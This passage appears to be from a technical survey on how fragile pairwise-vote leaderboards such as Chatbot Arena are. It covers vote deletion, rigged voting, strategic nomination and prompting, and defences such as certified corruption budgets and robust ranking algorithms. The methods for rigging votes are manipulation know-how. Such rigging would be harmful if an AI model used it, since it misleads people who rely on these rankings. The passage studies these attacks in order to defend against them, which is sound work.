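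The 23 trials give a rough idea of the size of the lead. Deleting a random share α of the votes typically moves a score gap by √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, which is 0.1 for α = 1%. If this erases the lead 23% of the time, the lead must be about 0.07 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a larger lead about 94% of the time. The sceptic is right about first place on Arena-55k, because the votes did not show which model was better. A reader who looked at the confidence intervals would already have known this.

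The objection is weaker when the leader has a larger margin. Huang and colleagues created such a case by removing the second-placed model and all its votes from Arena-55k. Changing first place then took 38 deletions, or 0.07% of the votes. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, or 0.1%. Both counts are much higher than two, but they are still small shares of the votes.

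They also applied the test to ranks based on confidence intervals, in which a model ranks below another only if their intervals do not overlap. Changing the set of models tied for first place took 29 deleted votes on Arena-55k and 160 on WebDev Arena. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the set changes as soon as one more model joins the tie. On Search Arena, deleting 25 votes added a model to the tie, while replacing the leader took 61 deletions.

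Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, in which the lower-ranked model must end up so far ahead that its whole confidence interval lies above its rival's. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena-55k, this took 19 deletions or 12 reversals, compared with two deletions or one reversal to change their order alone. They report that the stricter condition took 13 times as many changes on average. The ratio ranges from about 5 on MT-bench to 114 for deletions on WebDev Arena, and any average has to leave out the cases in which they found no such change within the 5% limit. For each dataset, they also chose the boundary where this condition was closest to being met, which was never the one between first and second place. Still, deleting 19 votes, or 0.03% of Arena-55k, can turn an undecided order into one that appears statistically significant.

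### Why more votes need not help

The earlier example's lead of 501,000 votes to 499,000 is statistically significant, yet deleting a small share of the votes would erase it. The same can be true of any score gap, because its standard error shrinks as the number of votes N grows, while the effect of deleting a fixed share of the votes does not.

Each vote's influence on a gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Multiply it by N and call the result ψ, which stays about the same size however many votes there are. Let σ be the standard deviation of ψ across the votes. The standard error of the gap is then σ/√N. Deleting a share α means deleting αN votes, each of which moves the gap by ψ/N, so the total movement is

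αN × (average ψ of the deleted votes) / N = α × (average ψ of the deleted votes)

and N cancels. The deletion erases the lead if the lead is smaller than this amount. Dividing both sides by σ gives the condition in the terms that Broderick and colleagues use: a result is fragile when its signal, the lead, is small relative to its noise, σ. Statistical significance depends on √N times the same ratio.

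Rankings also become more fragile as the number of models grows. Suppose all the models are about equally good and voters compare every pair equally often. With six models, deleting the worst-case 0.1% of votes can erase a lead of just under 2 points. With 64 models, it can erase about 14 points, because each model appears in only 3% of the votes, so 0.1% of all votes is a much larger share of those that separate the top two. These figures are the same for 50,000 votes as for 50 million. A leaderboard that keeps adding models while collecting votes at a steady rate per model will therefore become more fragile at any fixed α. The percentage of votes needed to change the top model is not enough to tell whether a ranking is unusually fragile.

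In economics, the test can reveal that a result depends on very few data points when the standard error does not. Broderick and colleagues found that in one study of small loans in Mexico, removing a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. One household's profits can be enormous, but a single vote can differ from its predicted result by only a limited amount, so no vote on an ordinary leaderboard can have that much influence unless a model has very few votes. An analyst can therefore predict most of what the test would find on a leaderboard from the size of the lead, its standard error and the number of votes. Huang and colleagues reply that standard errors assume independent votes drawn from one fixed population, which is doubtful when the same people vote repeatedly, and that counting deletions requires no such assumption. That is true,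 but the count doesn't measure how likely it is that exactly the most influential votes would be missing.

### What fragility says about the votes

The basketball results are the best reason not to treat fragility as a sign of cheating, because they show that close competitors can produce fragile rankings even from honest data. Removing only 17 of 109,892 games, about the same share as for Chatbot Arena's AI judge, changes the top team, and nobody suspects that the scores were invented.

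The votes that the test picks out are slightly suspect. In one of the two votes on Arena-55k, a user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred a Vicuna-13b answer that stopped mid-sentence to one from GPT-4-0125-preview. In the other, a student wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that mostly had little to do with C++ to the answer from the same GPT-4 model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare both pairs of answers. It rated the GPT-4 answer better each time, scoring the difference 4.5 and 5 on a scale where 5 means that one answer is clearly better.

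The users may have clicked the wrong button, voted carelessly or liked a shorter answer. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only which two models met and which one won, not the prompts or answers. Removing any other loss to Vicuna-13b would therefore have had the same effect. Weak models should also win sometimes, so deleting every upset would make the strong models look better than they are.

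Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that fails the test as less likely to hold for a somewhat different population, but they advise against throwing it out for that reason. For leaderboards, Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that an operator who finds a fragile boundary should report it cautiously, collect more votes there or delay the update. LMArena itself also deletes about 10% of its votes through its filter on repeated prompts, and where the lead is as small as it was on Arena-55k, the choice of filtering rule could easily decide which model comes first.

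A leaderboard can also pass the test with dishonest votes in it. If someone added 2,000 forged wins for one model to Arena-55k, that model would gain a large lead, and the ranking would look more robust because deleting a few votes would no longer change first place.

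## Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena and the defences against them

Chatbot Arena's main protection against biased votes is that it hides both models' names until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names are visible do not count. A dishonest voter who wants to promote a model must therefore recognise its answers, and researchers have shown that this is feasible. How far such a voter could move the ranking depends on how many votes a given change requires and how many the site lets through.

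### Votes and wasted battles

In January 2025 two groups added invented votes to copies of the site's public data to estimate how many rigged votes it takes to change a model's rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that deleted votes from Arena-55k, describe their simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Their simulated attacker starts battles (the site's term for comparisons), votes for or against one chosen model whenever it seems to appear, and otherwise leaves without voting. They refitted the Bradley–Terry scores after every 1,000 battles until the model reached the intended rank.

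| Model | Votes it already had | Change of rank | Rigged votes | Battles started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4,995 | 125th to 126th | 131 | 9,000 |
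| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The site draws two models out of about 130 for each battle, so any one model appears in roughly one battle in 65, and the attacker starts about 64 battles for each rigged vote. Models near the bottom of the leaderboard are easier to move because they have fewer votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues conclude that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but GPT-4o is an exception in their results.

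The simulated attacker recognises the chosen model 95% of the time and mistakes another model for it 5% of the time. In 64 battles without the chosen model, the attacker would wrongly spot it about three times, and so cast about three misdirected votes for every useful one. The published counts of rigged votes are too low to include these. Misdirected votes are spread over many models and probably change the ranking little, but the attacker would cast about four times as many votes as the table suggests.

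Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker who can recognise all the models can also use battles in which the favoured one does not appear, because every vote shifts every score a little. Their copy of the data had 1.7 million votes on 129 models. The favoured model gained about ten places on average when the attacker voted in all of 20,000 battles, and about four when the attacker voted only in those that included it.

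These gains are for an attacker who always identifies both models while nobody else votes. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by only about one place, but the gain fell to between four and six places when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles. Keeping the favoured model out of all battles did not stop the attack, because votes on other models still raised it by five or six places. The favoured model started at about 92nd place in these follow-up tests, so they show little about how easily an attacker could reach the top ten.

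### Extra models and chosen prompts

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation, including rigged voting, on a public LMArena dataset of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models. With up to 10,000 rigged votes added, the largest gain was 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than ten. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes.

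The other two kinds need no false votes. In strategic nomination, someone submits extra models that the favoured model beats more heavily than its rivals do. This works because the Bradley–Terry model ranks by total wins when all pairs meet equally often, and total wins depend on who else is in the contest. The same is true of the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

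In the earlier example, removing C puts A ahead of B. Adding copies of C instead widens B's lead, because B wins 90 of 100 comparisons against each copy and A wins only 80. However many copies are added, B's lead cannot exceed 141 Elo points, the gap implied by the records against C alone.

Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the favoured one most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

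In strategic prompting, a person asks questions in an area where the favoured model is strong and then votes honestly, so they don't need to recognise the models. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place after battles with Hungarian prompts were added, and the largest gain was again 15 places. Combining strategic prompting with nomination raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models rose by more than ten.

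The largest of these gains are probably overestimated, because both tests add copies of existing battles. The study included languages with as few as 20 battles. If a model was lucky in a few Hungarian battles, copying them thousands of times repeats the luck, whereas new Hungarian votes would tend to correct it. The nomination test has the same problem, since a real copy of a model would collect its own votes.

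Its size also protects LMArena's main text leaderboard. It has over 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, and they found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. A gain that takes 2,000 votes in their data would take about 100,000 on the text leaderboard. The code and search leaderboards have only around 100,000 votes each, so they lack this protection.

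### Weighting the wins

Political scientists have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which has used the Borda count in elections. Nauru uses a harmonic version, in which a first choice is worth one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on. Low places earn almost nothing, and the same tactics seem to work much less well.

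Fleisig and colleagues adapted the harmonic rule to leaderboards. They rank the models by how many opponents each one beats head to head, and give the model at rank r the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

They then multiply each model's wins by its weight and fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary method, and they found that β = 0.75 gave the best compromise. The weighting cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8. The mean gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the rule prevents extreme jumps but still allows small ones.

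The weights also change the scores directly. If a win by i counts w_i times, the fitted odds of i beating j are multiplied by about w_i/w_j. With β = 0.75, the top two models in the head-to-head ranking have weights of 1 and 0.625, which adds about 82 points to the gap between them. If these two are close, a small number of rigged votes could swap their weights and change both scores by a large amount. Fleisig and colleagues leave the effect of the rule on other kinds of manipulation to future work.

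One proposed defence against strategic prompting is to group prompts, for example by language, and give every group the same weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking. But the dataset has about 40 languages, and with equal weights a few dozen votes in a rare language would count as much as all the English votes. An attacker could then shift the ranking with far fewer votes by voting in that language. Capping each group's weight would avoid this but would protect less against strategic prompting.

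### Checks on voters

A site can also make each rigged vote more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_preparation

where N is the number of battles, m is the number that one account may start, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without any defences, one account is enough, actions are almost free, and preparation costs about $440. If a site limits each account to 50 battles, the 35,000 battles needed to push ChatGPT-4o out of first place take 700 accounts. Requiring a login linked to an email address or phone number makes each account more expensive, and a CAPTCHA makes each action more expensive. They estimate that rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, or $77,000 for 35,000 battles. Logins have a cost for the site too, because people may vote differently, or not at all, once they are no longer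 anonymous.

Anomaly tests look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate how probable a voter's sequence of votes would be for an honest person, and compare that probability with those of simulated honest sequences. They flag the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated sequences are as improbable, so the test also flags about one honest voter in 100. It caught attackers who voted at random when their model was absent, but missed attackers who followed the public ranking in those battles.

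Their remedy is to publish slightly altered scores, so that attackers who base their votes on them behave differently from real voters. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the published scores less accurate. The remedy also conflicts with sharing vote data, because anyone with all the votes can compute the unaltered scores. LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which a newer policy has since replaced.

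Min and colleagues tested a filter that screens individual votes instead of voters, so it could catch an attacker who spreads votes over many accounts. It discards a new vote if the loser's chance of winning, estimated from past votes, was above 70%. Attackers who voted in every battle still moved their target model up six or seven places. The filter also removes honest upsets. When one model's estimated chance of beating another exceeds 70%, the filter would keep only that model's new wins, and the gap between the two would widen as votes accumulated.

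Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no check on voters can stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people. They disclosed the site's vulnerability to rigged votes to Chatbot Arena's developers in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and the developers were adding reCAPTCHA and logins. The developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

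Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these defences Arena uses now. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not mention logins, CAPTCHAs or checks on voters, and Arena invites people in its FAQ to cast as many votes as they like. The omission is only weak evidence that such checks do not exist, because operators have good reason to keep them secret. The policy does make strategic nomination harder, because a model must be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. But Arena may also sample new models more often, so someone promoting a newly released model would waste fewer battles.

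LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* addresses a separate complaint about private testing and unequal sampling. It defends showing the best models more often, whoever made them, as a way to improve the user's experience. LMArena's changelog entries from late April to October 2026 do not mention fraudulent votes, but they do include a correction for bias in honest votes. In May 2026 LMArena began counting battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. The site now estimates both effects as extra terms in the Bradley–Terry fit. It cannot correct for rigged votes in the same way, because it knows which answer was on the left but not which votes are rigged.

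### Certified corruption budgets

Khosravi and Huo propose certificates that leave the rigged votes in the data. Next to the claim that model i beats model j, the site would print a number B. With at least 95% probability, either the claim is correct or more than B of the votes on that pair are corrupt. This guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, even if attackers watch B change and time their attacks accordingly.

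The method treats the votes as a betting game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on i in every vote. With a bet size of 0.2, each win for i multiplies the money by 1.1, each loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If i is no better than j, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only a single check, so a site that recomputes it after every vote gets many chances to be wrong.

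A forged vote can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1.1. If K is the current amount, the number to publish is

B = log(K/20) / log(1.1), rounded down

If i wins 600 of 1,000 votes, log K is 15.04 and B is 126. The guarantee holds for the following reason. If i is no better than j, an attacker has forged N votes, and B is at least N, then K is at least 20 × 1.1^N. The forged votes can account for a factor of at most 1.1^N, so the honest votes alone must have brought K to at least 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening. Forging votes in a burst does not help the attacker, because the argument depends only on the number of forged votes. Each forged win also raises B by at most one, so forging votes cannot raise B faster than it raises N.

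The calculation is stricter for altered votes, because turning a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1. The divisor becomes log(1.1/0.9), and B falls from 126 to 60. The best bet size depends on i's true strength, so Khosravi and Huo run 14 gamblers with different bets and combine the results. They also prove that no valid method can do much better in the long run when there are no ties. For an item that wins 60% of its votes, the number of forged votes tolerated can grow by at most about 0.2 per vote. In their simulations, the certificate reached 0.17 per vote after 8,000 votes.

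The certificate was tested on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, by replaying them with forged wins added for the slightly weaker model of a pair. With 100 forged votes in one burst, an ordinary confidence interval supported the wrong order in 40% of replays, and with 400 it did so every time. The certificate was wrong in about 1% of replays. But the version of the certificate designed for forged votes failed in every replay when the attacker altered 100 votes instead, so a site has to decide in advance which kind of attack to guard against, or use the stricter version and accept a smaller B.

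On the unaltered votes, claims about clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones. The claim about the closest of the four pairs studied withstood about 200 forged votes. When the certificate had to cover every pair of models at once, it could not place GPT-4o (May 2024) above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was honest. The 129 models give 16,512 possible claims of the form "i beats j", and guarding against an error in any of them requires much more evidence for each.

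The certificate also covers only the head-to-head result between i and j, whereas their Bradley–Terry scores, which set the leaderboard's order, also depend on votes against other models. An attacker could therefore push j above i on the leaderboard by rigging j's battles with other models, without invalidating the certificate that i beats j. This contradiction could alert readers to rigging, but honest votes that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model can also produce it.

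## When true scores can be recovered from corrupted pairs

Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so votes on one pair can be used to detect false votes on another. If A is a 2:1 favourite over B, and B is a 2:1 favourite over C, then A should be a 4:1 favourite over C. If the record between A and C is far from 4:1, at least one of the three pairs is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the limits of this check when an adversary can alter, delete or invent whole pairs. They first exclude random error by assuming that every uncorrupted pair has so many votes that its win rate equals the true probability.

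### A falsehood without contradictions

In their example, five items have weights of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21 (out of 70), and people have compared seven of the ten pairs. An adversary who wants to promote items 1 and 2 changes the three pairs that link them to items 3, 4 and 5, and leaves the other four unchanged.

| Pair | True chance that the first item wins | Reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
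| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |

The reported chances fit the false weights 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 exactly, so no check on the votes can reveal the change. Item 2 now ranks first, item 1 has risen from last to second, and item 5, the true leader, is third.

The adversary did this by multiplying the odds on all three linking pairs by 3.5. This raised items 1 and 2 by 218 Elo points each and did not change the order within either group. Any chain of comparisons that returns to its starting item crosses between the groups equally often in each direction, so the factor cancels.

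Two false pairs would have been almost as effective as three. The records would contain a contradiction, but the two false pairs would be consistent with each other, so the uncorrupted one would look like the mistake.

### Honest pairs must outnumber corrupt ones across every cut

A cut divides the items into two groups, and a pair crosses it if it has one item in each group. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the votes determine the true weights if and only if honest pairs outnumber corrupt ones across every cut.

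The five items illustrate why the condition is necessary. If at least half of the pairs across some cut are corrupt, the adversary can make them all consistent with the same shift of one group's weights relative to the other's. Pairs within each group fit the true and shifted weights equally well, so only the crossing pairs can distinguish the two, and the uncorrupted ones are not a majority.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different sets of weights each fit a majority of the pairs across every cut. Put two items in the same class if both sets give the same ratio between their weights. Because the sets differ, there are at least two classes. Consider the cut between one class and all the other items. The two sets give different weight ratios for every pair that crosses this cut, so each pair's record can fit at most one of them. The two sets therefore cannot both fit a majority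 of these pairs, which contradicts the assumption. So only one set of weights can fit a majority across every cut, and if the honest pairs always have the majority, it is the true set.

The theorem describes the worst case. Even if most of the pairs across a cut are corrupted, the true weights may be easy to find when the corrupted records don't agree with one another. Using the theorem to test a proposed set of weights would require counting the agreeing pairs across every cut, and 64 models have about 9 × 10¹⁸ cuts.

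Recovery depends more on the sparsest cut in the comparison graph than on the total number of pairs. Suppose 1,000 items form two groups of 500. People have compared every pair within each group, but have compared each item with just one item from the other group. That makes 250,000 pairs, of which 500 link the groups. An adversary who corrupts 250 of these links makes it impossible to tell how the groups rank against each other, while changing only 0.1% of all pairs and at most one of each item's 500.

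Real comparison graphs can be weaker still. Agarwal and colleagues examined two datasets previously used to test ranking methods, one of votes on GIFs and one on YouTube videos. Both contain cuts where corrupting a single pair is enough to prevent recovery of the true scores. Any item with only one or two opponents creates such a cut around itself.

### The one-quarter threshold

Erdős–Rényi graphs have no thin cuts, so a limit on each item's corrupt pairs is enough to protect all of them. Let each of n items have about np pairs, and let the adversary corrupt at most a share γ of them, counting deletions and inventions. Take a cut with s items in its smaller group. Each of those items has about (n − s)p pairs across the cut, and the adversary can corrupt at most γnp of them. The honest pairs keep their majority if

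γnp < (n − s)p/2, or γ < (n − s)/(2n)

When a single item is compared against the rest, the limit on the fraction of each item's pairs that can be corrupted is about 1/2. It falls as the smaller group grows, and reaches 1/4 when the groups are equal. In an even split, half of an item's pairs are with items in the other group, and corrupting half of those is enough to remove the uncorrupted majority. With 20 pairs per item, about ten are with the other group, and the adversary needs to corrupt five.

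Agarwal and colleagues prove that γ = 1/4 is a sharp threshold in large random graphs. If γ is below 1/4 by any fixed margin, honest pairs almost certainly have a majority across every cut. If γ is above 1/4 by a fixed margin, the adversary can almost certainly find a cut to take over. The result needs np to be a large enough multiple of log n, since otherwise some cuts may have far fewer pairs than expected. An attack at the threshold requires corrupting a quarter of all the pairs in the data, because the adversary needs half of the pairs across an even split.

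Random graphs also make a proposed answer easy to check. The true weights are the only ones that fit more than three quarters of the pairs at every item. A simple majority at each item would not be enough, because in the even-split attack the false weights fit all the pairs inside each group and half of those across the cut, or three quarters of every item's pairs. The check takes time proportional to the number of pairs, but it can only confirm an answer the analyst already has.

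### Finding corrupt pairs from cycles

To find the weights, Agarwal and colleagues first use cycles to remove corrupt pairs. On an uncorrupted pair, the odds of u against v are w_u/w_v. The product of the odds around a cycle of uncorrupted pairs is 1, because each weight appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. If the product is not 1, the cycle contains at least one corrupt pair.

In the example with the five true weights, suppose the adversary changes only the pair 3 and 4, raising item 3's chance from 1/2 to 3/4. The odds around items 3, 4 and 5 now multiply to 3 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 3, and those around items 1, 3 and 4 multiply to 1/2 × 3 × 2 = 3. The odds around the triangle of items 1, 2 and 4 still multiply to 1. Either the pair 3 and 4 is corrupt, or each failing triangle contains a different corrupt pair, so at least two pairs are corrupt. The explanation with the fewest corrupt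 pairs is correct here.

Searching through every possible explanation is too slow for a large dataset, so they use a linear program, an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. It gives each pair e a number x(e) between 0 and 1, which acts as a degree of suspicion. The program makes the total suspicion as small as possible under two rules:

- In every inconsistent cycle of up to 4 + log n/log(np) pairs, the suspicion must add up to at least 1.
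- At every item, the suspicion on its pairs must add up to at most log(np)/(125 log n) times the number of those pairs.

The filter then deletes every pair whose suspicion is at least log(np)/(5 log n), and a spectral method estimates the weights from the rest.

The filter deletes every corrupt pair. Suppose a corrupt pair u and v survived. Random graphs are so well connected that a short chain of surviving honest pairs would still join u to v, even after the adversary and the filter had removed some pairs. The chain and the corrupt pair would form an inconsistent cycle, so their suspicions would have to add up to at least 1. But every surviving pair has suspicion below the deletion threshold, and the cycle is too short for the total to reach 1. The filter also deletes some honest pairs, but the cap on suspicion at each item limits the loss to 4% of that item's pairs.

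This proof covers much less corruption than one quarter. It works only if the adversary corrupts at most a share log(np)/(125 log n) of each item's pairs, which is 0.8% even when people have compared every pair. With 1,000 items, each item needs about 170 opponents before the proof allows one corrupt pair per item. The one-quarter threshold would allow about 42 corrupt pairs per item with that many opponents. Sparse graphs have longer chains, so the required suspicion spreads over more pairs and the filter needs a lower deletion threshold. If the number of opponents grows only in proportion to log n, the share it covers shrinks towards zero as items are added.

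Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method can close this gap or the problem is inherently hard. Their method is already slow on dense data because its running time grows with the sixth power of the average number of opponents, so it takes 64 times as long when that number doubles.

With a limited number of votes, chance alone keeps cycle products away from 1, so the filter has to allow some tolerance. The error in the estimated weights then shrinks like √(log n/L), where L is the number of votes per pair. This matches the best known rate for honest data. However, the proof uses a very wide tolerance. For 1,000 items with a 10:1 ratio between the largest and smallest weights, that tolerance means the filter treats no triangle as inconsistent until each pair has about 21,000 votes. The method may need far fewer votes in practice.

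The filter may also delete honest pairs when sincere preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Least-squares ranking also uses cycles, but to measure how badly votes fit any ranking. Corrupt voters can leave bad votes on every pair, so limits on them need a separate theory.

### How the filter did in experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the filter on 50 items with random weights, each compared with about eight others. The simulated adversary split the items in half at random and made one half look much worse, cutting its share of the total weight to 2%. They varied the corruption rate from 5% to 25% and averaged 50 trials at each rate. One version used exact honest win rates, and another had about 1,565 votes per pair.

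The errors of maximum likelihood and a spectral method rose steadily with the corruption rate when the filter was not used. With the filter, the error stayed roughly level until the rate became high and some corrupt pairs passed it. For a graph like this, the theorem covers corruption of only 0.4%, which is less than one pair per item, so the filter worked at rates far above those the theorem guarantees. However, the attack was easy to spot because it changed the odds across the split by a factor of about 49. A smaller shift would be harder to tell from chance, but it would do less damage.

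They also used two datasets of complete rankings, Sushi (16 items) and Irish (12 items). They treated the weights fitted to the original data as the truth, kept a random 30% of the pairs and inserted false ones. The filter again gave much smaller errors than the ordinary methods. This is encouraging because real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the test is small. Each item had only three to five honest pairs on average, and a corruption rate of 25% amounts to about one false pair per item.

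A gentler adversary, which added random pairs that fitted a different set of random weights, produced similar results.

### Separating a low-rank matrix from sparse errors

Another way to find corrupt pairs is to treat the whole dataset as an n × n matrix M, whose entry for i and j is the log-odds that i beats j. Under the Bradley–Terry model this entry is θ_i − θ_j, so M is the difference of a matrix that is constant along each row and one that is constant down each column. M therefore has rank at most 2. Corrupting a pair changes only its two entries, so if the adversary corrupts few pairs, the observed matrix is a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one, in which almost all entries are zero.

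Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, use an established method, robust principal component analysis, to separate a low-rank table from errors in the data. The method alternates between fitting the table and setting aside the entries that fit worst, until both parts stabilize. *CURATRON* proposes it for cleaning the votes that developers use to train language models.

Their guarantee requires the adversary to corrupt fewer than n/(512μ²r) of the entries in each row, where r is the rank and μ, which is at least 1, measures how much the table depends on a few items. With r = 2, the limit is below 0.1% of a row, so with 1,000 items it allows no corrupt pairs. Nguyen and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first proven to tolerate O(n) corrupt comparisons per item. The limit does grow in proportion to n, but the cycle filter's guarantee, published four years earlier, allows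 about eight times as many corrupt comparisons when people have compared every pair.

The matrix method's running time grows roughly with n² on a complete table, while the bound on the cycle filter's running time grows with n⁸. The matrix method also allows some preferences that the Bradley–Terry model rules out. For example, a rock, paper, scissors cycle among three items also produces a table of rank 2, so the matrix method can fit it without treating it as an error.

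However, the method suits data in which people compare many answers to the same prompt, and much of the data that Nguyen and colleagues have in mind is not like that. They assume a fixed set of answers that people compare with one another many times. They add an algorithm for filling in missing comparisons, and report that it reconstructs the table accurately when many entries are missing or corrupt. But in HH-RLHF each answer appears in only one comparison, so every row of the table would have a single known entry, and the rest of the row could be almost anything.

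### Adding only honest comparisons

The monotone adversary only adds honest comparisons to a random graph. Yet for several years, the proven accuracy guarantees were weaker with these extra comparisons than without them.

Rank Centrality, for example, uses a random walk that moves from an item to a given opponent with probability equal to the opponent's share of the votes between the two, divided by a number d. This d must be at least the largest number of opponents that any item has. Suppose 1,000 items have about ten opponents each, and the adversary adds every missing pair among 500 of them. Now d must be over 500, and the walk stays at an item with ten opponents for about 100 steps on average. The spectral gap becomes much smaller. The error bounds in earlier proofs divide by this gap, so they grow.

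Other proofs, for both Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood, analyze each item by replacing the random results of its comparisons with their expected values. This works well when pairs enter the graph independently and all items have a similar number of opponents. An adversary who sees the graph before adding pairs can break both conditions. Bounds for arbitrary graphs need neither condition, but Yang and colleagues point out that one of them can require about n times as many comparisons as necessary on a sparse random graph.

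Their remedy is to reweight the pairs, giving each a weight between 0 and 1. The weights of an item's pairs may add up to at most 2np, about twice an item's expected number of pairs in the original random graph. Within these limits, they choose the weights that maximize the graph's algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian. This eigenvalue is large when no group of items is nearly cut off from the rest.

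Good weights must exist because the enlarged graph still contains the original random graph. Giving weight 1 to the original pairs and 0 to the added ones would almost certainly produce a connectivity of at least np/2. Nobody can tell which pairs are original, but it is enough to find weights that do about as well. Yang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such weights in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph.

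With these weights, maximum likelihood matches the accuracy it would have had on the original random graph, up to a constant. It also finds the top K items with a nearly minimal number of votes, at most about log² n times the minimum when the gap between the Kth and (K+1)th scores is large. However, the method gives little weight to many honest votes, and the analyst needs a value for p to set the limits.

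Lee and colleagues first show in their May 2026 paper that unweighted Rank Centrality keeps its usual accuracy if the spectral gap stays above a constant and each item's sampling probabilities are not too uneven. This covers data in which items form a fixed number of groups and people compare items within a group more often than across groups, by at most a constant factor.

Using Yang and colleagues' weights removes the condition on the gap, but the resulting error bound is optimal only when each item has at least around √n opponents. With 10,000 items and 20 opponents each, the bound is about six times the optimal rate, ignoring constants. The constants are also very large, since the theorem requires at least 10,240 votes on every compared pair.

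Their two simulations used between 30 and 135 items. In one, the items formed three equal groups. The comparisons covered every pair within the first group and every pair between the first and second, none between the first and third, and only a few of the rest. The unweighted spectral gap shrank as items were added, but weighting kept the gap steady and reduced the error. The other simulation used plain random graphs, where weighting raised the spectral gap but did not improve accuracy, so the gap alone does not determine the error.

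### Is reweighting necessary?

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, prove that it is not, apart from a logarithmic factor. They drop the spectral gap of the walk and use the algebraic connectivity of the graph with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Its Laplacian is the curvature matrix H from the influence formula without the factors p(1 − p):

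L_D = Σ n_ij · x_ij x_ijᵀ

Each extra vote adds a term that cannot lower any eigenvalue, so the connectivity λ_D never falls when people add comparisons. If λ_D is at least a constant times κ² log n, where κ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, then both ordinary maximum likelihood and ordinary Rank Centrality almost certainly have an error on every item of at most

C · κ · (log n)^(3/2) / √λ_D

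for some constant C. The walk's d does not appear. That makes sense, because any d that is large enough gives exactly the same Rank Centrality scores and changes only how fast the walk moves.

For maximum likelihood, the proof starts from the median error and counts the items whose errors exceed it by some amount. Each time that amount rises by a fixed step, proportional to κ√(log n/λ_D), at least three quarters of the remaining items drop out. For 1,000 items, the count is at most 500, then 125, 31, 7, 1 and 0. The number of steps grows like log n, which is why the bound has an extra factor of log n.

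The results compare as follows when the original random graph has np opponents per item, each compared pair has L votes, and κ is a constant:

| Result | Method | Bound on the largest error, constants aside | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Weighted maximum likelihood | √(log n/(npL)) | npL at least of order log³ n |
| Lee and colleagues | Unweighted Rank Centrality | √(log n/(npL)) | Spectral gap above a constant |
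| Lee and colleagues | Weighted Rank Centrality | √(log n/(npL)) · (1 + √n/(np)) | L at least 10,240 |
| Yang and Ma | Unweighted maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality | log n · √(log n/(npL)) | npL at least of order log n |

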